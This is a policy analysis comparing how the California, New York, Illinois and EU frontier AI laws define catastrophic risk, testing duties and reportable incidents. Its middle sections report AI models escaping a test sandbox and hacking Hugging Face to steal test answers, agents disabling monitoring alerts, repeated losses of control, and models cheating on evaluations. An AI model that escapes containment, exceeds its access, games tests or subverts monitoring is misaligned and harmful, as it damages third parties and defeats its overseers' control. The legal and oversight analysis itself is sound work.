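A firm faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, misleads the public about it, fails to publish a required document or fails to report a critical safety incident. For the smallest firm in the "large" category, that is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue. A firm breaks its framework only if it breaks a promise it chose to include, so a developer that promises a study with 80 volunteers takes on more legal risk than one that promises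 "appropriate testing".

A serious argument for letting firms choose their tests is that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for this reason. A statute that had fixed a set of biology questions in 2025 would now require a test that the best models pass easily. This argument applies to writing particular tests into a statute, but a legislature could still require developers to run some test for each of the three kinds of conduct and let an agency update the details.

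### From SB 1047 to three state laws

SB 1047's definition of critical harm would have decided whether a company could release a model. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have banned commercial or public use of a covered model that posed "an unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm. Developers would also have needed a safety protocol before training, a way to shut the model down and an outside audit. Newsom agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe, but objected that the bill did not rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then appointed the working group whose report shaped SB 53.

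Most of the amendments to SB 53 between July and September 2025 narrowed the bill. The legislature limited the definition of catastrophic risk to a single incident and added the exclusions. It also dropped a plan for annual audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. One amendment broadened the bill by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 to more than 50. This probably has little effect on testing, because a model that could help someone kill more than 50 people with a pathogen could usually help them kill more than 100.

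| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early version | "Mass casualties" from a weapon | At least $500 million | Bill vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Amended before passage |
| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, original | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Replaced in March 2026 |
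| New York RAISE Act, amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

New York's legislature began with a bill closer to SB 1047. The RAISE bill it passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* gives its threshold for "critical harm" as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). She signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to changes. She complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity"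 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

New York's amended law adopts California's definition and all three exclusions, but its duties differ slightly in ways that could matter for testing. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the firm "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the firm "approaches" it. A firm needs the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. New York also gave rulemaking power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If that office decides what counts as enough detail about a biological test, New York may shape testing more than California does.

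California has a weaker way to revise its law. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. The state will therefore regularly reconsider which firms the law covers, but the list of harms that count as catastrophic will stay the same unless the legislature amends it separately.

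### What an Illinois auditor can check

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) describes the requirement as the first of its kind in any state. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees it as a shift from making companies document their processes to making them show that the processes work as intended.

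The engrossed bill, which preceded the final text, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor may read unredacted documents, but the developer can require this to happen on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report covers whether the developer "substantially complied", any material deviations and the quality of its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

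An auditor of this kind checks the developer's conduct and may never test a model. The audit's value depends on what the developer's framework promises. Suppose one company promises to run a biology study with at least 80 volunteers before every release, and to delay the release if the model raises the volunteers' success rate by more than 20 percentage points. An auditor can check whether the study took place before the release, whether it had enough volunteers, and whether the company delayed the release if the result required it. If a second company promises to "assess biological risk using appropriate methods", the auditor can confirm little more than that an assessment exists. The second company may get the cleaner audit even though the first has done more to find out whether its model is dangerous.

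Audits can still catch misleading reports of test results, because the duties under audit include the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor can compare a published summary with the raw results and could question a company that ran five tests but mentioned only the three reassuring ones. But an auditor has no clear authority under the bill to object that a threshold is too high or that a test is too easy.

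It is also uncertain who will do the audits. California's abandoned plan would have delayed them until 2030 to give an AI auditing industry time to grow, but Illinois will begin two years earlier. The Illinois bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are well established for company accounts but hardly exist for tests of dangerous capabilities.

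### Whether Congress will keep the definition

The federal proposals of 2026 do not agree on a definition. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reviews several ideas, including a pause on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves the process of making better AI, and a ban on "superintelligence". Such rules would apply according to what a developer is building, regardless of the likely number of deaths. Another idea is to require laboratories to evaluate internal models before using them to develop their successors. Testing would then happen earlier, at a stage when the state laws require only a summary of any assessment the firm has chosen to make. Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, finds this idea more practical, at least in principle, but asks who would set the criteria, which the state laws leave to the firm.

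The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026). The state definition does not require imminence, because it determines what firms must assess and disclose rather than what they may release. Evidence that a model could help a novice make a pathogen would be relevant under SB 53, but it might not persuade a judge that an attack was about to happen. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has said it will rewrite that wording.

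California, New York and Illinois share a definition of catastrophic risk and nearly all of the duties that follow from it. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the result a national standard in practice. Supporters of a federal law often complain about conflicting state rules, but that complaint is weaker here than in most areas of AI law. Londono (2026), for example, calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a comment on Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework, and argues for a single statute that overrides the states.

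Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026, when Morrison Foerster published *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*. All three states have prepared for one by letting firms follow an equivalent federal standard instead of some state rules. In California and New York this applies only to incident reporting, and the federal standard must be intended to "assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk". The engrossed Illinois bill would let firms follow a federal standard instead of the whole act, but only if that standard also required audits at least as strict as the act's. A federal law that defined harm differently might therefore not qualify, and firms would have to follow both sets of rules unless Congress expressly overrode the states.

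## Critical safety incidents and the Hugging Face breach

Besides requiring a published framework and a transparency report, SB 53 requires a frontier developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" to report it within 15 days to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). New York and Illinois use the same definition, but their laws were not yet in force in July 2026, when OpenAI models under internal test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Of the three laws, only California's could have applied, and the state decided that it did not.

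### The four kinds of incident

A critical safety incident is any of these events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

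Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. The harm from a catastrophic risk must also exceed the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

These conditions leave gaps. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a frontier model, the developer would have no duty to tell Cal OES until the theft had led to an injury. If a developer lost control of a model that then shut down a chain of hospitals, it would have to report the event if even one patient was injured. But if the hospitals moved every patient safely and lost $900 million, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer.

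If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has a shorter deadline of 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. But this deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it does not cover stolen weights that someone is about to use.

### What the legislature cut in 2025

The definition was wider in July 2025. Analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from that July and September show how it changed.

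| Kind of incident | July 2025 version | Version passed in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Any unauthorised access, alteration or theft | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophic risk | Harm when the risk materialises | Same wording, with a changed definition of catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
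| Deception of the developer | Any, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The committee listed these cuts among the changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns" and described them as limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". That description fits the change on weights, but loss of control had always required some harm, and the amendment removed financial harm from the list. The change on deception instead requires developers to judge how much danger an event reveals before they know whether they must report it.

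The state working group's advice to start with narrow criteria partly supported the cuts. But the group also wanted to uncover unlisted dangers, and a definition that requires an injury is poorly suited to that, since officials would usually hear about a fatal AI accident anyway.

### The breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI says it never meant to release the prototype and has since deactivated it.

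OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking real systems. Without being told to, the models left the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

California later alleged that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models or datasets. OpenAI found that the models also used accounts on four other online services. Nobody has reported any physical injury.

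Accounts differ on who noticed the problem first. OpenAI wrote in July that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. The attorney general wrote in the state's later complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. The difference matters because the 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer with weak monitoring may report late or never without missing the deadline.

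Anthropic and Meta disclosed comparable breakouts within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The day before its statement about Hugging Face, OpenAI had announced that another unreleased model had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

### Applying the definition

The definition covers only frontier models. If the OpenAI models were above the compute threshold, it does not matter that one was unreleased, because the duty to report does not depend on deployment. Cal OES's reporting form must include a field for whether an incident involved internal use.

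The category on model weights does not cover the breach. Hugging Face stores the weights of many other developers' models, but it reported that the agents had accessed customer datasets. Even if the agents had copied a frontier model's weights, the category would still not apply, because nobody was hurt.

The models' conduct closely matches the definition of catastrophic risk, but the harm was far too small to qualify. The models carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the definition lists. If Hugging Face had spent a hypothetical $5 million on its response, the damage would have been half of one percent of the threshold.

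Most people would expect the loss-of-control category to apply. SB 53 does not define the term, but OpenAI could hardly argue that it controlled models that were attacking another company without its knowledge. The category still does not apply, because nobody suffered bodily injury. Under the July 2025 wording, damage to "rights in money or property" would have been enough, and Hugging Face's costs in investigating and repairing the breach might well have qualified. The amendment that removed this wording probably decided whether California's law required a report.

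That leaves deception, which has several conditions that must all be met. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI was arguably not required to report. They see a case that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI by bypassing its restrictions and trying to pass its test with stolen answers. But the models may have just used every available means to finish a task, and a model can get past a control without deceiving anyone, as a burglar does by climbing through a window. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

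The next condition is that the deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and commentators disagree about whether this condition was met. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably does not apply, because OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking on a set task in a closed environment, not to find out whether the models would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

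Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better. "This behavior" refers to the deception of the developer, so the exception covers tests designed to provoke it, such as the o1 evaluation. If the exception covered every safety evaluation, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything by calling its internal work an evaluation. The exception also applies only to the deception category, so a developer would still have to report any evaluation that got out of control and injured someone.

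The hardest condition to meet is that the incident demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena argue that the breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage, and that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat. However, OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said it implied that abilities seen in tests also work against real systems. One can reasonably argue that an unprecedented autonomous cyberattack is fairly good evidence that a much larger one has become more likely. The statute does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase or how large it must be to count as material.

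The state took the narrower view and said that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That reading of the law's text is defensible, but it means that a developer has to answer difficult questions about deception and future catastrophe before the state receives any information, even though reports are meant to help officials answer those questions. This is Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the law.

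The deception category may better fit a later, less famous event. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The category describes subverting monitoring, and these agents were in everyday use, not in an evaluation designed to elicit deception. It would still be debatable whether the agents deceived anyone and whether the event showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

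The exception helps testing because developers can build evaluations for deception without having to report each case they elicit as an incident. But a developer that finds the same deception in the logs of ordinary internal work may have to report it. The law therefore gives developers slightly more reason to test for deception deliberately than to look for it in everyday use, where it would be stronger evidence of danger.

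### What a report would have told the state

OpenAI's voluntary announcement gave more information than a compulsory report would have required. Cal OES's form has to cover only the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know to judge an event like this one: how secure the test environment was, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long OpenAI took to detect and stop the breach, whether there had been earlier warnings, and when the company planned to restart testing and with what new safeguards. If the test environment was weak and the task put heavy pressure on the models to succeed, better engineering might prevent most repeats. A breach of a strong environment under ordinary pressure would be more worrying, because it would point to a problem with the models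 themselves.

California has not published how many incident reports it has received. Developers and members of the public file them confidentially through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. A low number in that summary would be weak evidence that models rarely escape, because an escape that injures nobody usually does not count as a critical safety incident.

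Employees can also report incidents, but their protection depends on a similar threshold. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general about a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law's disclosure rules. An engineer who saw a model escape without doing serious harm would have to decide whether the escape suggested a danger to more than 50 people.

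KQED noted that California requires companies to disclose when someone has hacked their data, but no equivalent rule required OpenAI to disclose that its models had hacked someone else. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, it would probably have been a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. But that law targets intentional break-ins, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

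### OpenAI asks for a wider law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. According to Constantin, OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, and set stronger security requirements throughout development.

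OpenAI's narrow definition of a serious incident would cover conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face breach clearly fits. The word "could" improves on the current law because it seems to include failed attacks. But the definition would exclude an attack that destroyed a company's data without revealing any of it, as well as an attack confined to OpenAI's own systems. It might also exclude a model copying its own weights to a rented server, since the weights would belong to the model's developer.

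The request is also partly wrong about where the gap in the law is. SB 53 already covers incidents during the evaluation of a frontier model if they do enough harm. The July breach fell outside the law because of the kind and size of the harm, so extending the law to earlier stages of development would not have covered it. The duty to monitor is the more valuable part of the request, because a developer could no longer avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

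OpenAI's motives may have been mixed. An expert quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suggested that stricter rules could protect the company's lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI has said that its own new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which a smaller developer would find harder to bear. This is a reason to base the monitoring duty on how dangerous a model is, but a weak reason to have no such duty, because a small company's model can also attack a third party's servers.

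Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED soon after the breach that he still considered the law strong but thought more work remained. But by September, Pho reported, he thought Governor Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing SB 1047 and signing the narrower law. SB 1047's safety protocol and outside audit would have given the state some influence over how OpenAI secured its research before the models escaped. The audit would have helped only if the auditor had looked at the test environment.

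### The attorney general uses older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, subpoenaed the company on 30 September and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law, in section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code concerns public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a whole community shares.

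Neither law requires 50 casualties or proof that a model deceived its developer. Bonta argues instead that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and assured the public that it tested its models under strict control.

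The state could still penalise OpenAI under SB 53 for breaking its published safety framework, so the complaint does not show that the law was useless. But the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke may not have been part of that framework. The older laws let the state argue about what OpenAI should have done as well as what it promised.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company added six incidents to the public list in September and began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. The two totals may cover different kinds of events, and some of the 80 may have been minor. Still, investigators learned of about three times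 as many incidents as OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily.

Bonta complains that OpenAI refused to describe all the incidents and answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) quotes Bonta's warning that such models endanger "anything connected to the internet". OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. He said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with the attorney general's office.

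The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total at most $400,000. They could be much higher if it counted a violation for every customer whom OpenAI misled. The court orders matter more for testing because they could set security and monitoring requirements for evaluations, which SB 53 leaves to the developer.

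A lawsuit is a slow and uncertain way to set such requirements. It begins after the harm, applies to one company and may end in a settlement that gives other developers little guidance. Bonta uses OpenAI's long record of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that the company knew the risk, so other developers may become more careful about what they write down.

### Proposed repairs and their costs

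The most direct fix is to require reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Arnold and Llerena would make model theft or a loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt. They would also include events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or expose failures of safety and security. The Hugging Face breach meets all of these criteria.

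This would give Cal OES more reports to sort. If five developers each lost control of agents as often as OpenAI says it did, the agency would receive more than 400. A looser definition could produce far more. METR, the evaluation group, found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and if every attempt were reportable, officials could easily miss the one in which a model attacked another company. Restoring the July 2025 wording would cause a milder version of this problem, because it set no minimum for financial damage, so an agent that wrongly spent $40 of a customer's money might count.

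Legislators can reduce this burden by choosing a trigger that engineers can recognise quickly. Engineers can often tell from logs whether a model gained access to a computer system that its developer had not authorised it to use. It may take months to decide whether the model was deceptive, or whether the event showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Officials could use those questions afterwards to choose which reports to investigate.

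Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports, in which a developer describes its less urgent incidents together, perhaps once a quarter. METR has argued that periodic reporting saves time and removes the incentive to rush assessments just before a release. Developers could anonymise and combine minor events. The drawback is delay, since a developer that discovered an attack on 2 July might not describe it until October, far too late for a victim that had not noticed the intrusion. Arnold and Llerena would therefore keep fast reporting for the most severe cases. If writing a full report would interfere with the response, the developer could send a brief notice first and the details later.

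California already has a form of periodic reporting, in which large developers send Cal OES confidential summaries of risk from internal use. OpenAI's summary could mention the July breach only if the company had assessed what the breach implied about catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of requirement encourages companies to assess less if it sets no minimum standard for the assessment.

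The same motive not to investigate affects near-miss reporting. Suppose two companies each run 1,000 tests, and models escape 30 times at each company. One company reads every log and reports 30 escapes. The other reads 50 logs, finds one or two, and looks much safer by comparison. Wider reporting therefore needs a minimum amount of monitoring, and each report should state how many tests the company examined. Officials could then see that the second company had checked only 5% of its tests. A promise not to base penalties on promptly filed reports would also help, though it would make lawsuits like Bonta's harder to bring.

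A third proposal is to let an agency revise the list of reportable events by regulation. Arnold and Llerena argue that some kinds of event will become well understood and stop being worth reporting, while new ones will appear. Cal OES cannot do this now, because only the legislature can change what counts as a critical safety incident.

Rulemaking could help with both problems, since an agency that received too many trivial reports could raise the threshold without waiting for a new statute. But the agency would need staff who understand the tests, and developers would find it harder to plan if their duties changed often. Companies would also lobby the agency, as they lobbied the legislature, and could persuade it to narrow the definition again. A statute could guard against this by listing events that always require a report, such as unauthorised access to another organisation's systems,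 and letting the agency add to the list.

All of these repairs require the information to reach someone who can use it. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, because federal agencies have more expertise in national security and may be the only ones able to act. In California, Cal OES must limit access to these reports to staff with a specific need to know. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to be candid, but an emergency office can do little by itself with a report that a model has learned to disable its monitoring.

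## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of advanced models to look for "systemic risk", a very broad term with no minimum death toll or damage figure. A voluntary code of practice translates the term into tests. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess, and signatories decide which other risks are serious enough to test.

### What makes a risk systemic

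The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the model's developer, the companies that build products on the model, and the people who use those products.

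High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. If a new model writes convincing scam letters in Hungarian, but ordinary models could already do this two years ago, its developer can argue that the risk is not specific to advanced models, however much money people lose. An ability to run a whole fraud operation unaided might qualify while only the leading models have it. Once cheaper models can do the same, the risk could fall outside the definition without becoming less harmful.

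The Act's list of effects is broad, especially because it includes "fundamental rights" and "society as a whole". A tester who looked only for threats to life would miss most of it. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, so a rare disaster and a common smaller harm can both count, but it gives no figure for probability or severity.

The condition about spread rules out local failures. If one hospital sets up its copy of a model badly and sends patients to the wrong clinic, the harm is limited to that hospital's patients. But a flaw in the model itself could affect every hospital that buys a product built on it.

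### Which models the Act covers

The European Commission's text of *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Under *Recital 111*, the count includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data as well as the initial training.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be well before training ends. *Article 52* lets the developer argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument.

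The Commission can also designate a smaller model. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists criteria such as the number of parameters, the training data and the kinds of input the model accepts, and Recital 111 adds the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. If better training methods produced a model that could hack as well as the leading ones after only 5 × 10^24 training operations, the American state laws would not cover it, but the Commission could bring it under the Act with a single decision. This largely meets Newsom's objection that small models may be just as dangerous. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so a specialised model trained on genetic sequences would probably still fall outside the Act.

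The threshold of 10^25 operations may soon cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the code assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would face the systemic-risk duties. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the figure, which it can do without a new act of parliament.

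### The duty to test

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out four duties for developers of these models. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include documented adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming.

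A developer that never red-teamed its model would therefore break EU law, whereas in California it might have no red-teaming to summarise. But Article 55 does not specify which dangers to test for, how many tests are enough or what result is acceptable. Until a European technical standard exists, developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Those that do not follow the code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

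The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) supplied the missing detail in a chapter on safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. Following the chapter strongly supports a claim of compliance, but the drafters state that it is not conclusive evidence.

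### From an open definition to four risks

Recital 110 of the Act, an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation but imposes no duties, gives examples of systemic risk. They include major accidents, weapons, hacking, loss of control and models that copy themselves, as well as bias, discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy.

The code's drafters kept nearly all of this but gave the items unequal weight. Discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression became examples that signatories draw on when they make their own list of possible risks, alongside newer entries such as the concentration of power and the welfare of animals. Only four risks are compulsory for every signatory:

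- **Weapons of mass destruction:** the model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

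The word "specific" in the statute explains much of this selection. Help with a pathogen becomes more dangerous as models improve, but a small, old model can discriminate against job applicants as badly as a new one. The drafters also considered international practice, and all of their four risks except manipulation resemble the kinds of conduct in California's definition.

### How a signatory assesses a risk

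Signatories first write a safety framework that says when they will test and how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must then take each systemic risk through the same steps before they put a model on the market. For cyber offence, a company might proceed like this:

1. It writes scenarios, such as a criminal gang using the model to break into a regional electricity company.
2. It gathers information from outside the model, for instance from incident databases and interviews with security experts.
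3. It evaluates the model with methods such as practical tasks, red-teaming, simulations or studies of how much the model helps people. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to find behaviour that nobody expected.
4. It works out how the harm could happen and estimates its probability and severity, in numbers or in words such as "moderate".
5. It compares the result with risk tiers that it set in advance, adds a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

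The tiers for the four compulsory risks must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. But each company decides where to set its tiers, so two companies could run equally good tests and get the same results, and one could release its model while the other withheld its own.

Signatories must also run lighter tests throughout development, at points they choose in advance, such as each doubling of training compute. This partly addresses METR's objection that testing just before release comes too late.

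The rules on how to test are stricter than any in the American state laws. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, evaluators must bring out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. If a criminal gang could give the model hacking tools and let it work for a week, a test of 200 multiple-choice questions would not be enough. Evaluators must also minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and they must separately test whether the safeguards hold up against jailbreaks.

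The code also suggests that evaluators should have a relevant doctorate, have developed a recognised test or have three years' experience, and it gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. A team of six with a release due in a month would have to start on all four risks almost at once.

### Outside evaluators and the model report

Signatories must also have independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that qualifies as a safe reference. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on tests of general and dangerous abilities. A company releasing a smaller version of last year's model could often use this exception. The second is for a company that searches early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business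 days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

According to CSIS, industry objected that this requirement goes beyond the Act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Industry's reading of the statute is sound, since Article 55 does not mention outsiders. But the code is voluntary, and a company that rejects this part can try to convince the Commission that its own testing is just as good.

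After a model's release, signatories must continue to involve outside evaluators by giving enough of them free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the exception for similarly safe models applies. Signatories cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

The company must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, access to a model report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The full report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It includes all relevant test results, any available reports from outside evaluators, and at least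 five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official who reads the samples might notice, for example, that a model scored low on biology only because its filters blocked the questions.

Signatories must update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a replacement is due within weeks. They publish only a summary of the report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

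### A privacy risk that is not on the list

Suppose a new model can identify who wrote anonymous posts by comparing their style and details with other writing online. An employer or a government could use it to unmask 10,000 critics in an afternoon. This threatens privacy and freedom of expression, and any product built on the model could spread the ability. If only the leading models can do this reliably, the risk fits the Act's definition of systemic risk. But it isn't one of the four compulsory risks, because it doesn't involve hacking, manipulation or loss of control over the model.

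A signatory to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice can't ignore a risk to privacy or freedom of expression, since the code names both among its examples. The company should list the risk as a candidate, then decide whether it is specific to high-impact capabilities, significant for the EU market and able to spread at scale. If it meets all three conditions, the risk goes through the same steps as cyber offence, including outside evaluation, except that the company may use other criteria where measurable tiers do not suit the risk.

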